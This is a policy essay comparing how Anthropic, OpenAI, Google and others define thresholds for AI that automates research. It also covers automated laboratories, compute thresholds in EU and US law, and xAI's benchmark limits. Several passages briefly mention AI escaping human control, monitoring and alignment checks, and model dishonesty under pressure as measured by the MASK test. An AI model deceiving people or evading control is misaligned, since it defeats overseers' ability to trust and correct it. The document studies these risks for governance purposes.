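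Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's gains to general scaling, not to work on robotics. A better model can make existing robots more capable even if robotics researchers get no more done than before. It is unclear whether this would count under the February definition, which was about the work of research teams. The effect on the balance of power could be the same either way, so I think it makes more sense in robotics to track what robots can do than how fast researchers work.

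### Waiting for the physical world

AI researchers wait for chips, but they can often run another experiment as soon as they get them. A battery researcher may have to wait months to learn how a cell ages. A fusion team may share one machine with many others, and a new alloy may need a furnace that nobody has built. Once the research is done, the product still has to be manufactured and often approved by a regulator. A method that works for one sample may fail when used to make a million.

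People also do much of this work by hand. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports on visits to 12 scientific workplaces, where scientists used AI mostly at their desks. Some experiments were too valuable to risk an AI error. Laboratories and field sites limited what equipment people could use, and AI lacked the practical knowledge people gain by handling materials and instruments.

Checking results can be slow for good reason. Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, observed that people usually take doubling productivity to mean working faster, but showing that a scientific model can be trusted takes years of sustained work. AI might complicate that work. A laboratory that skipped it would look more productive for a while.

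The most detailed estimates of these limits come from medicine. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) concluded from published results that existing AI could make research about twice as fast. It suggested that future AI might speed up physical tasks by up to 25 times and cognitive tasks by up to 100 times.

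Those maximums don't carry over to a whole project if part of it can't be hurried. Let *c* be the share of the original time spent on cognitive work, *p* the share spent on physical work that AI can speed up, and *w* the share spent on unavoidable waiting. The overall speed-up is

*S* = 1 / (*c*/100 + *p*/25 + *w*).

If the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, the project goes about 8 times as fast. If they are 30%, 20% and 50%, it doesn't quite double in speed, even with the maximum AI speedup on everything else. A field could still progress faster by running more projects at once, but this helps less when each project depends on the results of the one before.

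One of the reviewed protein-engineering projects shows the difference between a demonstration and ordinary practice. The project took six months with AI choosing the experiments, including shipping delays, compared with an estimated six to twelve months by the usual methods. Its developers thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and that continuous operation might cut it to one or two weeks.

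Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly accelerate designing and running experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools to be a critical bottleneck. The interviews predate the models of 2026, so I would now give less weight to the doubts about designing experiments, but not to the doubts about running them, because a better model doesn't make cells grow faster.

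### How much faster are automated laboratories?

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out, provide the most direct evidence of AI speeding up physical research. The A-Lab at Berkeley, an early example, made 36 target compounds in a 17-day run, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). *AI4X Roadmap* says such laboratories cut experimental cycles from months to days.

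*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much these systems help. It used the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. The median was 6, so if the reference method needed 60 experiments, a typical system would need 10.

The usual reference method was to choose experiments at random, which no competent chemist would do. If a chemist could get the same result in 20 experiments, the laboratory's advantage in this example would be 2, not 6. Only 40% of the 111 studies reviewed tried to benchmark performance. Many of the comparisons also replayed data from old experiments, which is cheaper than running two new series but leaves out some of the ways real experiments go wrong.

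The factor is based on the number of experiments, not the time they take. Robots can save further time by working through the night, but a faster search may barely shorten the total time from idea to product. Suppose a new battery material takes ten years to reach the market, including six months of searching for it. Making the search six times as fast saves five months, so the material arrives only about 4% sooner.

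These results are good evidence that AI can accelerate particular stages of research in materials and chemistry. None of the studies was designed to test whether any energy field as a whole is progressing twice as fast, and the results don't show that one is.

### Weapons research behind closed doors

The US government intends to use AI to speed up weapons development. The White House announcement includes a plan to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. A week after the Genesis Mission began, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", AIP reported.

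A weapons agency could measure some of AI's effect on its work quite well, because it knows how long its past programmes took. It might compare the time from approved design to certified component before and after it adopted AI. But outsiders can't see its records, and a developer may not know how a government uses its model. A detailed public test would also be dangerous, since it could reveal which research problems matter most.

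The most realistic arrangement is probably for cleared government staff to run the test and publish only a broad verdict. IFP suggests officials could report progress on national security goals to Congress in classified briefings. Anthropic is already connected to the wider programme as one of at least 24 organizations that have signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy. Members contribute resources such as computing power and gain access to the department's data and expertise. Its agreement might help Anthropic learn how much its models speed up energy research, but presumably wouldn't let the company publish anything about weapons.

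### Replacing one specialist

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to be whether a model could significantly help dangerous groups. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed it to whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Whether a model can replace a specialist is easier to judge than whether it accelerates a field, because a specialist's job has limits. Testers can ask what the specialist contributes and whether the model contributes the same. They don't have to measure a field's rate of progress or guess how fast it would have moved without AI. They compare a team that has the model with a similar team that doesn't, and the baseline stays fixed at the best models of 2023. A model that reliably fails at one essential task can't replace the specialist, just as it couldn't replace a whole research staff.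 In May, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses.

Even where the test is easier to apply, applying it is not easy. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that this verdict depended on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. The threshold is defined by reference to scarce experts, who are also hard to recruit as testers.

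Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 called the new wording of the threshold a clarification, although the company's policy page says that it revised the threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the new wording makes the threshold harder to cross. Mowshowitz agrees in *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, and adds that the wording treats scarce expertise as the only important bottleneck. I think they are right that the threshold is harder to cross, since a model could greatly help a dangerous group without replacing a leading specialist.

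The new threshold also misses groups that already have specialists. Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was uncertain how much its models might accelerate these groups' work. A model that made an expert team five times as fast without replacing any of its leading members could fall short of the threshold, even though the phrase "dramatically accelerate" was meant to cover such models.

A similar test could still be useful in energy and robotics. Testers could give two teams of recent PhDs the same unpublished problem in battery chemistry or robot control, assign a leading specialist to one team and a model to the other, and have other experts grade the results without knowing which team had the model. For design work, the test might take months instead of decades. It wouldn't show that a whole field had sped up, especially in fusion, where machines may be scarcer than people. But a model's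 success in several fields would be a warning, and the test would suit the earlier, more easily measured thresholds that Anthropic has said it might add.

### If another field moves first

Anthropic's decision to test only AI research is a reasonable first step. The physical delays in the other three fields make it likely that a general model would transform AI research first. Testing every field poorly could also be worse than testing one decently, if people were reassured by a negative result.

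But AI has already transformed one scientific problem, predicting the structure of proteins, without first automating AI research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. It depended on a public collection of protein structures that began at an American national laboratory. IFP expects many of the Genesis challenges to need purpose-built models too, and notes that some fields lack the data or instruments for AI to help much. A field with plentiful data and easy ways to check results could therefore advance early, while neighbouring fields barely changed.

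Testing Anthropic's models in more fields would not catch a specialized system that another organization built. It might catch a general model that had learned to direct such systems but gave AI researchers little help.

The November declaration changes the purpose of a wider test. Once a model qualifies as highly capable because of AI research, finding that it also accelerates battery research adds no new duties under Anthropic's policy. Governments could still use that finding to see which field was speeding up and how long they had to prepare. If AI research is an early sign for the other fields, they should speed up next, but Anthropic has published no test that would show whether they have.

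## How do other developers define the same danger?

OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, but each company defines them differently. OpenAI's lower threshold covers a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a good assistant. Its upper threshold requires a superhuman scientist or progress five times as fast as in 2024. Google has one threshold for faster progress, without specifying how much faster, and another for replacing a research team.

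### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk the company tracks. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and in November the company used it to rate its newest models.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of its risks. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence for this can be either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.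 OpenAI gives the example of four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

The two levels are far apart. If the assistant doubles each researcher's labour, the square-root formula used earlier implies that algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be five times as fast, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast, which takes an uplift of 9² = 81. Anthropic's doubling, which takes a ninefold uplift by the same formula, is between the two. These figures are rough, partly because an engineer who can't choose research directions may add less than a second researcher would.

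The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how a superhuman research scientist would differ from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level. The missing definition matters because OpenAI requires safeguards at that level even during development, but at High only before deployment.

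The fivefold test is more precise than the superhuman scientist test, but its warning would come late. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm that the pace was sustainable, it would by then have made as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 rate would have produced.

### A faster pace, or an automated team

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, sets two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has substantially accelerated "from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost.

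Google doesn't specify how much acceleration is substantial, which years count as historical, or whether it means its own progress or the whole field's. "Any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, so that a model that replaced a single group of five would qualify, or it could mean every team, which is close to Anthropic's standard of the whole research staff. The second reading fits Google's reasoning better. Google fears that someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could use it to reach much more powerful capabilities quickly, and a model that could replace only one small group probably wouldn't allow that.

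Google recommends security level 3 on RAND's scale for the acceleration level and level 4 for the automation level. It recommends the lower security level for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from systems of models built into a company's way of working, so someone who stole only the model would gain less. If Google is right, a company's measured rate of progress is a poor guide to how dangerous its model would be if stolen, because much of that speed would depend on systems the thief didn't have.

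| Threshold and date | What AI must replace or equal | Speed-up | Baseline | Cost limit | Does expected progress count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | One engineer assisting each researcher | None | 2024 | None | No |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | A superhuman research scientist, or the speed-up alone | Fivefold, for several months | 2024 | None | No |
| Google acceleration, April 2026 | Nobody | "Substantial" | "Historical rates" | None | No |
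| Google automation, April 2026 | Any AI research team at Google | None | None | About the same cost | No |
| Anthropic substitution, July 2026 | The whole research staff | None | None | Within a factor of five | No |
| Anthropic acceleration, July 2026 | Nobody | Twofold | Fastest earlier pace, and today's pace without AI | None | Yes |

Because of the cost limits, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold before reaching Google's automation level, even if Google's level required replacing only one team. For example, a model that could replace a company's entire research staff at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

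Only Anthropic lets a forecast decide the verdict, but Google also uses forecasts. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag when a model might reach a level before the next full assessment. If a model passes one, Google studies how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan. OpenAI has also acted on preliminary evidence, restricting work on its GPT-6 Astra model in August because the model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

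### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and China

A version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates Anthropic's February rewrite counts twelve developers with published policies. Amazon's policy, from February 2025, has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. The threshold doesn't specify a speed-up, baseline or cost. Microsoft's policy, from the same month, tracks "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks unaided, including AI research.

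Meta's February 2025 policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated research. xAI's August 2025 policy also had no such threshold, though it used benchmark scores as triggers for some other risks. All four policies are from 2025, and companies revise them often, so they are weak evidence of the four companies' current thresholds.

None of METR's twelve developers is from mainland China. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Alongside it, the laboratory tested models for the risk of AI research escaping human control.

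### Twice as fast, with the senior researchers still at work

Suppose a company has 500 researchers. Fifty are senior, with at least one on every team, and they choose the projects and judge the results. AI can do most of the work of the other 450 but can't replace the senior fifty. The company's capability index rose by 10 points in 2024 and would rise by 10 this year without AI. With AI it rises by 20, and the trend is likely to steepen.

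The company fails Anthropic's substitution test but crosses the threshold through acceleration. It also passes OpenAI's High level, since doubling progress would take far more help than one assistant per researcher. It falls well short of Critical, because a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes 10 weeks, and OpenAI's example requires 4. An AI that can't replace the senior researchers also presumably isn't a superhuman research scientist.

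By Google's standards, the company has probably reached the acceleration level, because a doubling would normally count as substantial. It hasn't reached the automation level, because every team still needs someone the AI can't replace. If one team consisted only of junior researchers, the conclusion about automation would depend on what Google means by "any".

The thresholds diverge more when the facts change slightly. In each row below, the senior researchers remain irreplaceable.

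| What happens at the company | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google acceleration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises the pace from 10 points to 20 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| The pace would have fallen to 5, but AI keeps it at 10 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI raises the pace from 10 to 12, and the company expects 20 next year | Borderline | No | Unclear | Yes |
| More chips raise the pace from 10 to 30, and AI raises it to 60 | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

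In the second row, AI is as useful to the researchers as in the first, but only OpenAI's High level reflects this, because it is based on how much AI helps people, regardless of whether ideas have become harder to find. In the last row, the company moves six times as fast as in 2024, which exceeds OpenAI's fivefold requirement for Critical even though AI only doubled the pace. Whether the model reached Critical would depend on how much of the speedup OpenAI attributed to it.

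The same company would also have different duties under each policy. OpenAI would have to reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying the model. Google would need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before developing it further. Anthropic would need an outside review if it heavily redacted its Risk Report, and would have to delay only in certain competitive situations.

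### From below High to High in eleven weeks

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. On 3 September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the same result for OpenAI's next major model, though the evidence was closer to the High threshold.

The most realistic of the five tests in that card uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold for High. The other tests covered writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, speeding up the training of a small model, improving existing models through further training, and machine-learning competitions. OpenAI warned that success on the small-model test doesn't demonstrate an ability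 to design and run training at the largest scale.

None of these tests directly measures what the High level describes. An assistant's value depends on how much more the researcher gets done, which a debugging score doesn't measure. A model that fixed only half the bugs might be very valuable if those bugs were holding up large projects. Even fixing every bug might save little time if most delays came from waiting for chips.

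OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after the card, contains more direct evidence. It announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had just rated its best released model below the level of one assistant, even though its agents were already logging 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, equivalent in hours to three assistants for the average researcher.

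The ratings can be consistent with the hours, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of an engineer's. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. But a human assistant would also need some guidance on a day-long task, and we can't tell how far the agents fell short without knowing how much guidance that would be. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI pointed out that it also had far more computing power.

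On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, remained below that level. OpenAI called Astra the first model it was deploying externally at High, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting the result instead of dodging it. He noted that the company had increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he didn't expect them to be enough if the danger were at its greatest.

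OpenAI also had little outside scrutiny of these ratings. The forum post on its red line found that in the card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators. OpenAI had used two for biology and three for cybersecurity. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the outside laboratory Irregular again tested the model's hacking ability, while all five self-improvement tests came from OpenAI's own suite.

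In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, which implies that Google had not reached its acceleration level. The report also found that AI was starting to automate some components of the work, with people still involved.

Google's policy allows it to base such findings on its own rate of progress as well as on tests. Google reasons that someone else might try harder than a weapons-risk tester to draw out a model's abilities, but nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. This approach is sensible and avoids the weakness of OpenAI's debugging score, but it makes the findings depend on data that only Google has. An analysis of the April revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described it as an improvement overall but criticized its reliance on internal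 judgement with limited outside accountability.

### Fields other than AI research

Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold for automating research on energy or robotics. Google says it focuses on AI research because a model's ability to do it is a risk factor for many kinds of harm. Google's other capability levels mostly concern misuse, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and none depends on how fast a field advances. A model that transformed battery research without helping AI researchers would not cross a threshold at OpenAI, Google or, now, Anthropic.

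OpenAI comes closest to a wider definition in biology. Its Critical level for biology concerns an expert trying to develop a new pathogen, so it covers help with original research. To prepare, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, who helped it identify bottlenecks such as creative ideas, new designs and laboratory automation. A study of AI's effect on legitimate laboratories would examine much the same bottlenecks. Microsoft's category of expert-level autonomy could cover any field, though the example Microsoft gives is AI research.

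Some documents also put less emphasis on AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, although OpenAI may consider it part of loss of control.

### The cost of different lines

Within about six weeks in autumn 2026, Google found no significant acceleration, Anthropic declared its threshold met and OpenAI announced a High rating. These verdicts aren't enough to rank the three companies, because OpenAI's High rating is compatible with progress only 1.2 times as fast as before, Anthropic's declaration rests partly on models it hasn't built, and Google never specified how much acceleration it would have considered significant.

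If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Anthropic would comfortably have passed OpenAI's High level by October, and probably Google's acceleration level too. Whether Anthropic had observed a sufficient acceleration under its own July wording was still in dispute.

The mismatch also weakens promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic must delay in some cases if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It can't determine this from OpenAI's High rating, because a model can be rated High without being highly capable. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches how others protect similar models, so it has to decide which models are similar. If companies can't compare their models, each can more easily persuade itself that it is doing as much as the others.

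Restrictions tied to one model may move the work to other models. When OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra-class models in August, the computing power it allocated to them in the training runs it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to its other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI meant those restrictions to secure a particular model, so the shift wasn't a failure. But a company trying to slow automated research as a whole would achieve little if its researchers could switch to a slightly weaker model below the threshold.

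Having several definitions has some value, because nobody knows the right threshold and a single definition would give every company the same blind spots. OpenAI's High level can detect AI's contribution in a year of steady progress, which Anthropic's acceleration test misses. Anthropic's test, however, can flag a doubling before it happens. If the industry had settled on one wording in 2024, it would probably have had to change it since.

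Companies could keep their different thresholds and still report the same measurements. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself, and it hopes for shared measurement standards. It has made a small start by sorting its agents' work into categories that Epoch AI devised for research at any leading AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If both published their models' scores on a common version, along with the date staff could first use each model, outsiders could calculate whether either company had doubled its pace and apply whichever threshold they preferred.

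## Would training compute or benchmark scores make a better threshold?

Neither training compute nor benchmark scores would be a good way to decide which models need the strictest precautions. Compute is reasonable for deciding which developers have to test their models, and the European Union, California and New York already use it for roughly that purpose. Benchmark scores measure a model's abilities more directly than compute does, but they go out of date quickly and are easy to distort. xAI, which develops the Grok models, published fixed score limits in 2025 and had dropped them by mid-2026.

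### Three laws with a compute line

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society that are specific to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, these rules cover any model with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

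A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but it doesn't need permission to go ahead with training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

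The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can contest the presumption by submitting benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model isn't among the most advanced. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

California and New York set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the enacted California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. In both states, a company that trains a model above the line is a "frontier developer", but the fullest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These larger companies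 must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about new models and report dangerous incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
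| Can a developer above the line contest it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the capability thresholds? | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
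| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

Lawmakers in both states narrowed these definitions before settling on them. In California, they removed SB 53's coverage of models below the compute threshold and the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, according to a State Assembly analysis. In New York, the National Law Review described an earlier definition that also required more than $100 million in computing costs and included models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The amended law contains neither provision. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

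### Estimating a model's training compute

For many large language models, training compute is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

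Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is slightly above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. The formula assumes the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them, and for those *P* should be the number used per token.

The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the average share of that speed actually used. If the same developer used 5,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at half speed for 56 days, the total would again be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could use one method to check the other.

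The difficult part of measuring training compute is deciding what to include. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model that a developer uses for distillation. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to lower precision.

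Estimates of training compute must be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith and finish at 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The developer must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if that happens.

### What compute has in its favour

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Companies have to reserve chips long in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. That gives a regulator months to prepare, and gives the developer time to arrange security before it has a model worth stealing. Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't guarantee this advance warning, because the company may need several generations of models to establish that progress has doubled.

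Compute is also easy to calculate. The formula above takes one line of arithmetic, while testing whether a model can replace a leading biologist requires the help of leading biologists. Outsiders who can't see a company's records can sometimes roughly estimate compute from its chips and electricity use, and the EU's AI Office can request documents on both computing resources and energy consumption.

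Two inspectors with the same records should also get similar estimates of training compute. METR could give only a wide range for Anthropic's speed-up, even with access to the company's internal data, and a 30% error in a compute estimate is small compared with that range.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can apply a definition before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three, but it does much worse at predicting harm, which isn't on the department's list.

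### The same ability for less compute

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is imperfect partly because better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Most estimates cited earlier put this gain between 3× and 10× a year. At 3× a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Some evidence suggests that the gain for smaller models has been only about 1.5× a year, and at that rate the same ability would take about 3 × 10²⁴. At either rate, models below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable each year.

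Distillation makes the problem worse. Suppose a company has a model with 500 billion parameters that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Another developer uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens and 4 trillion others, which takes another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute counted for the smaller model is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the European threshold, although it may have learned many of the larger model's skills. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) acknowledges that training on another model's reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced abilities with far less computation.

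The Commission's guidelines limit this gap when a company distils its own model. They treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, which suggests that a smaller version would have the same status as the larger one. It isn't entirely clear how this fits with the rule that excludes the larger model's training compute. New York's earlier definition dealt with distillation more directly, but the amendment removed it.

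Another company can also improve a finished model with a fraction of the compute used to train it. In Europe, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make it better at AI research without exceeding that limit.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after training. A reasoning model uses about a hundred times as much computation to write 10,000 tokens before answering as it does to write 100, but its training total is the same. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models. All three laws count the extra training behind some of this improvement, but none counts the additional run-time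 computation behind the rest. They also don't count the computation used to run thousands of copies at once, which is how a company would automate its research.

### Should the line go up or down?

In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi had earlier written in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary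 legislation* (2026), but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July text.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. To pick out the most advanced models, it has to rise with the compute that leading companies use. That has been growing 4–5× a year, so a threshold that was right in 2023 would have to be about 90 times as high by 2026, near 10²⁷ FLOP. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve. If they improve 3× a year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over the same three years, and the two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

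European law favours a threshold that rises as the best models improve. It defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that this level isn't fixed. A company might therefore escape the rules in 2028 with a model as good as the best of 2026, because other models would by then be much better.

A threshold that rises as models improve suits a concern about the balance of power better than a concern about misuse. A country gains little advantage from a research model that all its rivals already have. But a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become safer when better models appear, and it may become more dangerous as more people get access to it.

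### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold only has to identify which developers should look for danger, not measure the danger itself. Most of the duties in the three laws require developers to do that kind of checking. If the threshold covers 30 models and 27 turn out to be harmless, the result is 27 unnecessary rounds of tests and paperwork. The same error would be much worse if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

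This is convincing for models above the line but doesn't help with dangerous models below it. The EU can designate those models if someone notices them, but California and New York would need new legislation. California's lawmakers acknowledged this in SB 53, noting that models from companies that are smaller or behind the frontier might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future.

A first filter is also only as good as the tests that follow, and none of the three laws explicitly requires a test for automated research. California defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A company whose models doubled the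 pace of AI research would not have to report this unless it thought the doubling made such an incident more likely.

Internal use is a further difficulty in Europe because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before a company puts them on the market. The Commission counts some internal uses as putting a model on the market, such as those essential to providing a service to customers, but it is debatable whether using a model only to help design its successor would qualify. California covers internal use more clearly, requiring its larger frontier developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

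### Grok's score limits

A fixed benchmark score looks like a good compromise between compute and human judgement. It measures what the model does, and a company that has published the threshold in advance can't easily reinterpret it after a bad result. If the test is public, anyone with access to the model can repeat it.

In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) suggested limits on several benchmarks. Its example for a test of practical virology was 15%, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two limits for releasing a model:

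- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Both numbers concern how the model behaves, not how capable it is. xAI also listed tests of its models' knowledge of virology, laboratory methods and hacking, but published no limits for the scores. It suggested it might publish the share of its code written by its models, again without a limit. So the two thresholds could show whether some safeguards were working, but not whether a model had become capable enough to need stronger ones.

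The limits were weak even as tests of safeguards. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass, but if each answer were independent, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who asked 100 would have a 98% chance. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would also pass. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written after xAI published an earlier version with the same MASK limit, argued that the test had almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model.

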